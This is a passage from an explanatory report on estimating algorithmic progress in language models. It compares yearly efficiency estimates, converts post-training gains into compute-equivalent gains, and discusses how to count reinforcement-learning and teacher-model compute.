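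Scher's critic also argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were driving Scher's results, since their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong but still thought the method unreliable. When Scher kept only the models with the most trustworthy compute estimates, the slopes ran from 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year, and they changed a lot depending on choices that should not matter. Scher replied that, for this reason, he didn't trust any particular number. But most of the slopes were above the 3x he had previously believed, so he thought he should raise his estimate. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

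That reply is a good defence of "well above 3x" but a much weaker defence of 60x. Scher's and the critic's predictions were also closer than their argument suggested. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model that scored 65.9 on the index and was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, but added that this would overstate what he considered real catch-up progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests.

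### The estimates together

Ho's survey covers all of these estimates. He describes the evidence as shoddy and finds problems with every method, including his own. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods lead to that conclusion. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's older models. His own best guess is 10x, but he says it might be different on another day.

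| Estimate | Models | Measure | Yearly rate | Interval | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.7x (usually given as 3x) | 1.8x–6.3x; later 1.5x–64x | Pre-training only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Up to 2025, without distilled models | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x | Post-training gains that raise scores |
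| Same paper, regression | Up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 20x | 7x–40x | As above |
| Same paper, bands of ability | Up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 10x (median) | 2x–400x across bands | As above |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | METR time horizon | 3.5x | 2x–37x | Post-training gains that lengthen the horizon |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x | 2x–30,000x across levels | Post-training gains and distillation |
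| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 57x | As above | As above |
| Scher, overall guess | Judgement | Catch-up progress | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) | As above |
| Ho, best guess in the Epoch AI survey | Judgement | Capability in general | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) | All training compute, including post-training |

Dividing one row's estimate by another's is not a reliable way to measure the yearly contribution of post-training, because the rows differ in too many other ways. Dividing Scher's median of 16x by the 2.7x of Ho and colleagues gives about 6x, but dividing the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, which also includes post-training, by 2.7x gives only 1.3x. Scher's data starts in the year that Ho and colleagues' data ends, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up since. Scher follows the most efficient model at each level, while Ho and colleagues fit a curve through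 efficient and inefficient models alike. Scher also counts gains from distillation, which can happen during pre-training as well as after it.

The compute figures are also a problem, because little has been published about post-training compute. These estimates therefore mostly compare the finished model's performance with its pre-training compute. For this reason, Ho labels all the benchmark and time-horizon estimates "mostly pre-training" in his survey, even though the scores include post-training gains.

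A cleaner measure would compare the same models before and after post-training. Scher did this for the two Qwen models whose training compute differed about elevenfold. The newer model, which used less compute, was already very close to the older one before post-training and was clearly ahead afterward. Most of the saving in compute for this pair therefore seems to have come before post-training. However, Scher had to use different benchmarks for the two stages, and one pair is too few to generalize to the field.

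Researchers have continued to reuse these estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x based on Ho and colleagues, Ho's survey and Scher. Bengio and colleagues give 2x to 6x and cite a 2024 study. That range matches the original interval of Ho and colleagues, so the Bengio report may be using a pre-training rate while describing post-training as a growing part of progress. In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled four older estimates. Three of them leave out post-training, and the fourth is a hardware-adjusted rate of 3.22x a year, based on falling run-time prices. He finds it reassuring that this rate is close to the one from text prediction. Epoch AI's running list of its work on software progress includes no new yearly estimate since Ho's survey in February.

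### The level of performance and the direction of comparison

For image classifiers, measured progress was faster at higher performance thresholds, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the difference at around a factor of ten. Rates for language models also vary widely, but they don't consistently rise with the threshold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the rate is 3x to 5x a year in the lowest bands of ability, 300x to 400x a little higher up, and 2x in the highest. Scher's rate falls from almost 30,000x at a score of 45 to 2x at 50. This inconsistency suggests that much of the variation is noise from fitting trend lines to a handful of models.

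Fitting one equation to all the data avoids choosing a performance level. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* explains that the fit needs a lot of good data and assumes a particular law for how performance grows with compute, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

An estimator also has to choose whether to measure the compute gain at the score of a model trained with old methods or one trained with new methods, because the two choices can give different but equally correct answers. Suppose that scores are zero at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with old methods and 12 with new ones. An old model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 30. The new methods reach 30 with about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, a saving of 3.2x. A new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60. The old methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the gain measured at that score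 is 10x.

Scher's lines scale new methods down to an old score, which suits forecasting how soon others can reproduce a capability. Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 scales old methods up to a new score, which is closer to what forecasting the frontier requires. The fitted equations mostly assume that the direction of scaling doesn't matter, but it does for scale-dependent methods such as those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

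### Laboratories that differ in efficiency

The equation of Ho and colleagues assumes that every laboratory has the same methods in a given year. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption is implausible and could bias the estimated yearly rate of progress in either direction. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their methods are. If those with better methods tend to use more data, the fit will attribute some of the methods' gains to data, and the estimated rate will be too low. But if they tend to scale up less because they can lead the market without it, the estimated rate will be too high.

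Whitfill gives one piece of evidence about the direction of the error. The exponent on training data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. They calculate the rate of progress in using data by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Because the rate is logarithmic, 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.1x if the whole rate were overstated ninefold.

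Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true improvement was 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% when good methods and large datasets had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ. In his survey, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

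Laboratories seem to differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds gaps of up to 61x between developers in the compute needed for a given capability. Improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5x over the whole period it covers, less than half of what Scher's median implies for a single year. These differences could partly explain the fastest estimated rates of progress. When an efficient laboratory releases a model shortly after an inefficient one does, a line drawn through the two models makes a difference between companies look like progress over time. In an extreme case that Ho gives, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and had used a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

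Including or excluding post-training does not fix this. Whitfill suggests either running experiments in which researchers randomly assign compute or methods, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing how good their methods were.

### Training aimed at the test

Benchmark scores can be inflated in two ways that mostly don't affect loss on ordinary text. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train on similar problems, and test questions leak into training data over time. If newer models have benefited more from this, their scores exaggerate how much more they can do with the same compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

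*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by splitting recent benchmarks into those with results reported by at least one major developer and those with none. If developers were training for the reported benchmarks, their models should look more capable on them. The models did look more capable on them by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the paper's trend for leading models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test would miss a developer who trained for a style of question common to both groups. Ho thinks that training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates of progress, since models carry over some of what they learn to other work.

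The age of the benchmarks affects the measured rate of progress even if nobody games them. The index that Scher used emphasizes recent tests, including tests of using tools over many steps, and he observes that almost nobody was training models for such tool use two years earlier. Older models therefore score badly on it partly because their developers were working on something else. Scher defends the choice by saying that he cares about the tasks people want done now. The index suits that purpose, but it gives a different rate from a measure of how cheaply a developer could now build the equivalent of GPT-4 for the tasks GPT-4 was built to do.

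A benchmark's subject may matter more than its age. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how high a score a developer can expect from a given pre-training budget with current post-training. It uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to trace the upper edge of scores on six benchmarks. On four of them, an edge fitted to earlier models still described later ones closely, but on mathematical reasoning the edge kept moving up.

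This is hard to reconcile with a general rate of 10x a year, which should have changed the edge on most benchmarks. The explanation could partly be that benchmarks near their ceiling have little room to show improvement. But mathematics is also where reasoning training helps most. Measuring performance with mathematics alone would show steady gains for a given pre-training budget, while using the four stable benchmarks might show almost none.

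## Convert a post-training gain into training compute

Reasoning training might raise a model's mathematics score by 20 points. The efficiency factor A is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so to include this gain in A, an estimator has to work out how much training compute would raise the score as much. The usual tool is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Following Davidson and colleagues, the estimator tests a model trained with compute C, both with and without the enhancement, estimates the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score, and divides C′ by C.

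C′ is harder to get than the results of the two tests. It is a guess about a model that often doesn't exist, because training it would cost several times as much as training the original. Estimators base the guess on how scores rose with compute among models without the enhancement, and most of the errors in a CEG can arise in this step.

### What a point is worth

Suppose a benchmark score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by s points for every tenfold increase. An enhancement that adds d points then has

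CEG = 10^(d/s)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, an enhancement that adds 20 points is equivalent to 10x more compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 10 points, a developer would need two such increases to match the same enhancement, so it is equivalent to 100x.

| Points bought by tenfold compute | CEG of a 20-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3.2x |
| 20 | 10x |
| 10 | 100x |
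| 5 | 10,000x |

The enhancement does exactly as much for the model in every row. Only the alternative gets worse.

Real conversions are just as sensitive. Davidson and colleagues examined a technique that improves a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Earlier verifiers were trained on whether the final answer was right, while the new one was trained on people's checks of each step. This added about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher than a smaller one, so the 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8x. If the 200-fold increase had added only 10 points, the same technique would have been equivalent to a 69x increase.

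A search-based scaffold called LATS gained 39 points over an earlier scaffold on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. To estimate how scores rise with training compute, Davidson and colleagues had only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by 15 points and, on common estimates, by a factor of ten in compute. At that rate, a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400x. The calculation extrapolates from one tenfold increase in compute to 2.6 of them. If the two models had differed by 20 points instead of 15, the answer would be 89x. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

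An estimator can avoid the slope by looking for a small enhanced model that beats a large plain one. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute. Its CEG on those tests is therefore above 20x. This is safer than extending a line, but it gives only a lower bound, and the bound depends on which larger models happen to be available for comparison. (Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.)

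### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied these methods to published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the enhancements they could convert were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and some by more than 20x. The low fine-tuning costs they reported reflect practice at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models got about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training compute until reasoning methods changed this around September 2024.

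A single number per enhancement hides how uneven the gains were.

| Enhancement | Best result | Weakest result | Fine-tuning cost, share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | No significant gain in translation | About 0.1% |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | 43x on one text collection | Almost nothing on two others | Under 3.3% |
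| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on a set of language tests | About 2x on two other tests | None |
| Cleaner scientific training text (Minerva) | Over 67x on hard mathematics | About 5x on easier tests | About 10% |
| Instruction training (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions | Nothing on many language tasks | About 0.3% |

Minerva is Google's PaLM model trained further on scientific papers, with their mathematical notation kept intact. On the two hardest tests, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM with 540 billion, which had taken 67 times the compute. On the two easier tests, a Minerva with 62 billion parameters fell slightly short of the 540-billion PaLM, so the gain there must be below 9x, and a fitted line gives an estimate of 5x. Difficulty may explain this difference in gains better than the survey's distinction between mathematics and science,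 because one of the easier tests, GSM8k, consists of mathematical word problems.

The fitted line gives stranger results on the hard tests. On MATH, a test of competition problems, it estimates that the cleaner text is equivalent to 1,700x the training compute. When Minerva also generates many solutions and submits the most common answer, the estimate rises to 1.2 million x. Davidson and colleagues find some of these figures implausibly high and suspect that a straight line doesn't describe how scores rise with compute. They can still defend the 67x estimate because it comes from an actual comparison of two models.

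InstructGPT's 3,900x depends on how performance is measured. OpenAI made this version of GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on examples of people following instructions and then using reinforcement learning based on human preferences. Judged by how often people preferred its answers, the fine-tuning improved it more than a 30-fold increase in scale would, and the reinforcement learning more than a further 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get 3,900x. They acknowledge that this measure is too optimistic, because the reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers people prefer. On three other tests (of truthfulness and summarising), the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which supports a gain above 130x. On the remaining tests there was often no gain. An estimator could therefore cite the same survey for a gain of 1x, 130x or 3,900x from the same training.

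### When the comparison breaks down

A CEG is defined using the most efficient training run at each level of compute, but real training runs are often less efficient. Davidson and colleagues first used the PaLM models to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and got about 9x or more on several tests. The largest PaLM had been trained on too little text for its size, so it scored worse than its compute should have allowed. This made extra compute look less useful and the prompting look more useful. In an appendix, they repeated the estimate with models that probably had a better balance of size and training text, and the gain fell to between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. Part of the drop may come from the tests, which involved less mathematics.

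On the eighth test, AQuA, the calculation gave 0.05x, which Davidson and colleagues treat as meaningless. It would equate prompting for step-by-step reasoning with a 95% cut in training compute, even though the prompting raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than ten points. The figure was so low because that model had scored worse than the one with 52 billion parameters, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

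Sometimes no C′ exists. A scaffold can let a language model play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment, which a bare model of any size cannot do. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many scaffolds and suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. That would measure progress among scaffolds but give no value for the first one. Byrnes calls such changes unquantifiable for the same reason, and for these cases he seems to be right. An inclusive estimate built from CEGs will therefore leave out some of the changes that did most to make models useful.

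Published results are also biased upward. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when it makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest valid comparison for each test. They have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures together show that cheap enhancements can improve performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute.

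### Reasoning models

Ho and Berg got their 10x estimate for reasoning training, which Epoch AI published in August 2025, with the same procedure. They used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line because a score can't go above 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer. A model at 50% would then reach 75% with ten times the compute and 90% with a hundred times. Reasoning training that takes the model from 50% to 90% would therefore have a CEG of 100x. A straight line through 50% and 75% would give only 40x. The curve's shape matters most near 100%, where small differences in score convert to large gains. Moving from 96% to 98% would count as a gain of about 4.5x, and no amount of compute would match a perfect score.

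After getting about 9x for o1 on GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock competition problems. They included o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3. The gains were again on the order of 10x. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's Claude models gained more on MATH. So even within mathematics, a gain measured on one test doesn't reliably carry over to another.

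One flaw probably makes the estimates too low. The later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, and Ho and Berg didn't separate the two. Their curve therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much of it would be needed to match o1. Other flaws could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Berg had few models to fit, some test questions may have leaked into training data, and the result depends on how long the reasoning model is allowed to think. Versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a larger thinking budget tended to show larger gains, so reasoning training has a single CEG only at a given budget. Toby Ord attributes most of the gain to longer thinking, whereas Ho and Berg estimated half.

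They couldn't extend the method much further. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few usable models for a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning version, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek's V3 also can't serve as a baseline without reasoning training, because although the reasoning model R1 started from V3, V3 was itself partly distilled from an earlier version of R1.

The result supports a gain of "several times, and quite possibly ten" on these tests, but it doesn't distinguish 5x from 20x. The gain is also no larger than many in the 2023 survey. Reasoning training stands out because it helps with most of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked, whereas tools or instruction training had often helped with only a few.

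Nobody seems to have published a similar conversion for the models of 2026, and Epoch AI lists none after Ho and Berg's. A conversion would probably be harder now, because the method needs a recent model without reasoning training as a starting point and a test on which the newest models don't already score near the maximum.

### Gains that overlap

An estimate of A needs a rate per year, but a CEG is a single gain. Multiplying together the gains from the enhancements that appeared in each year gives the right rate only if each enhancement adds as much to an already enhanced model as it did to a plain one.

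Results from AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, suggest that it often doesn't. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score at the point where they joined. A model with 300 million parameters and all six techniques beat the plain model, which had taken about six times the compute. The combined gain is therefore above 6x. Six separate gains of 5x, which would be unremarkable in the 2023 survey, would multiply to more than 15,000x. (AlphaCode's techniques were smaller changes than most of those in the survey, so they may not have been worth 5x each to begin with.)

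Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn the survey into a yearly trend anyway. They wanted to know how much more capable an openly released or stolen model would become as people found better ways to use it. They discounted each gain for overlap with earlier ones of the same kind, and ended up with totals of 169x for data and fine-tuning, 161x for choosing among solutions, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolds and 16x for tools. Then they combined the five, from largest to smallest:

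total = 169 × 161^M × 45^(M²) × 44^(M³) × 16^(M⁴)

M measures how well the different kinds combine, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 they multiply in full, and at 0 only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition and partly by checking which values gave reasonable results for a few combinations. Their best-fit trend is a factor of 10 a year.

That choice largely determines the result. Their list starts in May 2020, with a 26x gain from putting examples in the prompt, and ends in October 2023. The rate between those two endpoints is close to their fitted rate when M is 0.6, but other values of M give very different rates.

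| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Yearly rate since May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169x | 1.7x |
| 0.3 | About 1,200x | 3.1x |
| 0.6 | About 46,000x | 8.9x |
| 1 | About 860 million x | 160x |

There is hardly any evidence for choosing between these rows. Davidson and colleagues suspect strong diminishing returns, since full multiplication would soon give absurd totals. But Lifland and colleagues found one case that points the other way. On HotpotQA, they estimated gains of about 4x for the ReAct scaffold, 400x for LATS, and 1,800x for the two together, slightly more than the product. They had expected LATS simply to replace ReAct. They say their work contains a lot of guesswork and that experiments are needed. Eli Lifland later listed the 10x among his evidence on software progress but advised taking it "very lightly".

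He also compared successive generations of Qwen models at similar training compute and estimated how much extra compute the older generation would have needed to match the newer one. One pair showed a gain of almost 4x in seven months, which would be about 11x a year, while two others showed little improvement over three months. His best guess was about 4x a year. This method measures all the changes between generations together, so it avoids adding up separate gains that may overlap. But those changes include better pre-training, so the 4x can't be multiplied by a pre-training rate, and distillation may have inflated it.

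### Gains that vary with the task and the model

A yearly rate also needs one number for each enhancement, although the gain differs from task to task. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimated gains for an imagined "average task". They estimated a 20x gain on question answering for a web-browsing version of GPT-3, then multiplied by two fifths because browsing seemed to help with only some kinds of work, which gave 8x. This probably overstates the average. If an enhancement gives 20x on two kinds of task out of five and no gain (1x) on the rest, the geometric mean, which is the right average for multipliers, is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3x. This assumes that all five kinds matter equally, so a forecaster interested only in question answering should use the 20x.

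The CEG can also change with model size, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as a function, f(C), of the compute at which it is measured. Suppose reasoning training is worth 3x to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 10x to one trained with 10²⁶. If laboratories scale up training compute a hundredfold over three years, the measured gain more than triples even if nobody improves the method. An estimator who mistook this increase for new progress would predict that it would continue even if compute stopped growing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) therefore compares each new method with its predecessor at more than one level of compute, the minimum needed to separate the effect of scale from new progress.

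Some post-training gains seem to grow with model size. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a large Llama 4 model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake a model with 8 billion parameters, and it reached a much higher performance ceiling with the same training recipe. The larger model may have been better before this training, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from it. When Davidson and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting in models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, the benefit grew noticeably on only one test, AQuA.

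Whether a gain grows with scale can even depend on how many attempts the test allows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess models small enough for the researchers to vary pre-training compute a thousandfold. At every scale, fine-tuning on the correct moves made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. But when a model only had to succeed once in sixteen attempts, the benefit shrank as the models got larger. Fine-tuning that included written-out reasoning did better on this second measure, especially on hard puzzles. Chess puzzles are very different from what language models usually do, but few experiments on full-sized models have varied pre-training compute so widely.

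### Gains that happen once

Davidson and colleagues thought that majority voting and similar ways of choosing among answers might be "one time gains", because the techniques are obvious and there may not be much better ones to find. They expected more improvement from tools, training data and scaffolds, where later versions had already improved on earlier ones. The step-by-step verifier also improved on an earlier version, as its 8x gain came on top of the older verifier.

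Reasoning training seems to have brought both a jump in capability and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because developers haven't trained for such a setting, or because there is only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

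Epoch AI doesn't convert the faster line into a yearly rate for A, and there are good reasons not to. The steeper line partly reflects growing spending on reinforcement learning and longer thinking at run time, and the three measures that show it lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The conversion would rely on the standard accounting, in which capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a line twice as steep would mean squaring the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing 12x a year, it would now be growing 144x, and if training compute still grew 4x, A would have to grow 36x a year. With a line three times as steep, A would have to grow more than 400x a year.

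## Count the training compute behind the gain

Part of the steeper rise in capability since reasoning models arrived comes from extra spending on reinforcement learning. If an estimator leaves the compute used for that training out of C, the resulting gain is counted in A, the efficiency factor. Since A is effective compute divided by C, counting only half of the compute doubles the estimate of A.

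Estimates of training compute often omit post-training runs and nearly always omit the compute that went into a larger model that supplied training data. Even with a complete count, A can be misleading, because some methods save more compute as training runs grow.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then gives it reasoning training. The finished model scores as well as a base model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain is 10x if only pre-training counts. But the reasoning training took another 10²⁵ FLOP, so the laboratory used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and the net gain is 5x.

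If post-training takes a fraction f of the pre-training compute, then

net gain = CEG / (1 + f)

| Post-training compute, relative to pre-training | Net gain when the CEG is 10x |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9x |
| 20% | 8.3x |
| 100% | 5x |
| 300% | 2.5x |
| 900% | 1x |

For the first reasoning models the correction is small. Ho and Berg thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to o1's training compute, so their 10x would still be above 8x after the correction. In the bottom row the saving has gone, and the laboratory could have done as well by training a larger base model, if it had enough text. (More post-training would normally raise the CEG too, so the rows describe different models, and not one model at successive stages.)

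Leaving out post-training compute distorts the yearly rate of progress only if post-training's share of training compute changes. If the share is 30% for every model, the omission understates C by the same factor each year, and the estimated growth of A is still correct. If the share rises from 1% to 50% in two years, the omission inflates measured progress by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A rise from 1% to 85% over the same period would inflate it by a factor of 2.6 a year, nearly as much as the entire pre-training rate estimated by Ho and colleagues.

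Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has risen a lot. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months, 100% after eight and 1,000% after a year. Total training compute would barely change in the first four months but would grow more than fivefold in the last four. Epoch AI therefore thought in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than another year.

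During this period, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less compute than the one before it. Epoch AI's explanation is that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and required far less additional compute because post-training had used so little to begin with. OpenAI couldn't readily do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce a great many answers, which takes longer with a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and practice problems than it had time to prepare. Anthropic's models were better at programming, so OpenAI had reason not to wait. It scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

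In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The total falls by a factor of about 9, from $202 million to $22 million. Most of that reduction is a real improvement in method. But these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research computing, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Leaving experiments out of C is reasonable when a later developer can copy the result without repeating them, but C can then fall while the total compute used to develop the model rises.

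The analysis firm SemiAnalysis goes further and claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came only from post-training and more reinforcement-learning compute. If that is right, an estimator who set C equal to pre-training compute would record no compute growth over those 18 months and credit all of the improvement to methods.

The most concrete figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its own programming models. In February, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a model made by scaling reinforcement learning 20x further on the same base model as its predecessor. Post-training used more compute than pre-training the base had. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May, reports that 85% of the total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning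 on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Counting only the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 would understate the total by a factor of 6.7.

These are a company's claims about its own product, and the 85% figure should be read with caution. Cursor's recipe for the previous version began with further pre-training of Kimi K2.5, so some of the "additional training" is probably ordinary text prediction. A laboratory with a much larger base model could also do as much reinforcement learning as Cursor and report a far smaller share. Still, the trend toward more post-training compute seems clear. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that frontier post-training was fast coming to need more resources than many researchers had, much as pre-training had by early 2023.

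Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on the unit. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, where Epoch AI assumes they achieve 5–20% of their theoretical maximum, than in pre-training, where it assumes 15–35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a laboratory that split its chip-hours equally would do only a third of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning. A share of spending or chip-hours can therefore overstate the share of FLOP, and C should use the FLOP share.

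It is unclear how much further post-training's share of compute will rise. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Performance changed little when the share was somewhat above or below these values. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share instead rises and then falls as the compute budget grows, and pre-training always gets the most compute. Neither setting is close to a commercial language model. If the share does level off, omitting post-training compute will stop inflating estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, but it will still distort comparisons between reasoning models and plain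 ones.

### Teacher models

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. Developers also train the student on text that the teacher writes, such as worked solutions or rewritten web pages. This text is called synthetic data.

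The compute that distillation saves depends on whether the teacher model's training is counted. DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, which is a saving of about 33x if BERT's training is left out. If BERT's training is included, the total is about 103% of BERT's compute for a slightly worse model, so there is no saving. A developer can also divide the teacher's compute among several students. With n such students, each accounts for 3% plus 1/n of the teacher's compute.

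| How the teacher's compute is charged | Compute per student, relative to the teacher | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3% | 33x |
| Shared by 100 students | 4% | 25x |
| Shared by 10 students | 13% | 7.7x |
| All to one student | 103% | 0.97x |

The bottom row attributes too much training compute to DistilBERT, since BERT was useful in its own right and its developers would have trained it anyway. But the top row counts only the compute a follower needs, not what the field as a whole used to reach the capability.

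Generating training text with a teacher model takes compute, even if the teacher's own training isn't counted. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. If a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for every token generates a trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An estimate that counts only the student's training therefore omits more than three quarters of the combined compute.

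Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the training of its larger teacher model, but doesn't answer. The answer depends on the forecast. Someone predicting how soon a follower could reproduce a capability should leave out the teacher's training, because the follower doesn't have to repeat it, but should include the cost of getting the teacher's text. Someone estimating how much the whole field gets from its compute should count each teacher's training once.

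Outsiders often can't tell whether a model had a teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Dario Amodei has stated that no larger or more expensive model had any part in its training. But its training compute is still uncertain. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵, inferred from the model's benchmark scores. Using that estimate to measure efficiency would be circular, because it already depends on an assumption about how much compute such scores require. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used remarks about cost to estimate a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That ninefold range is wider than the twofold difference between a gross gain of 10x and a net gain of 5x.

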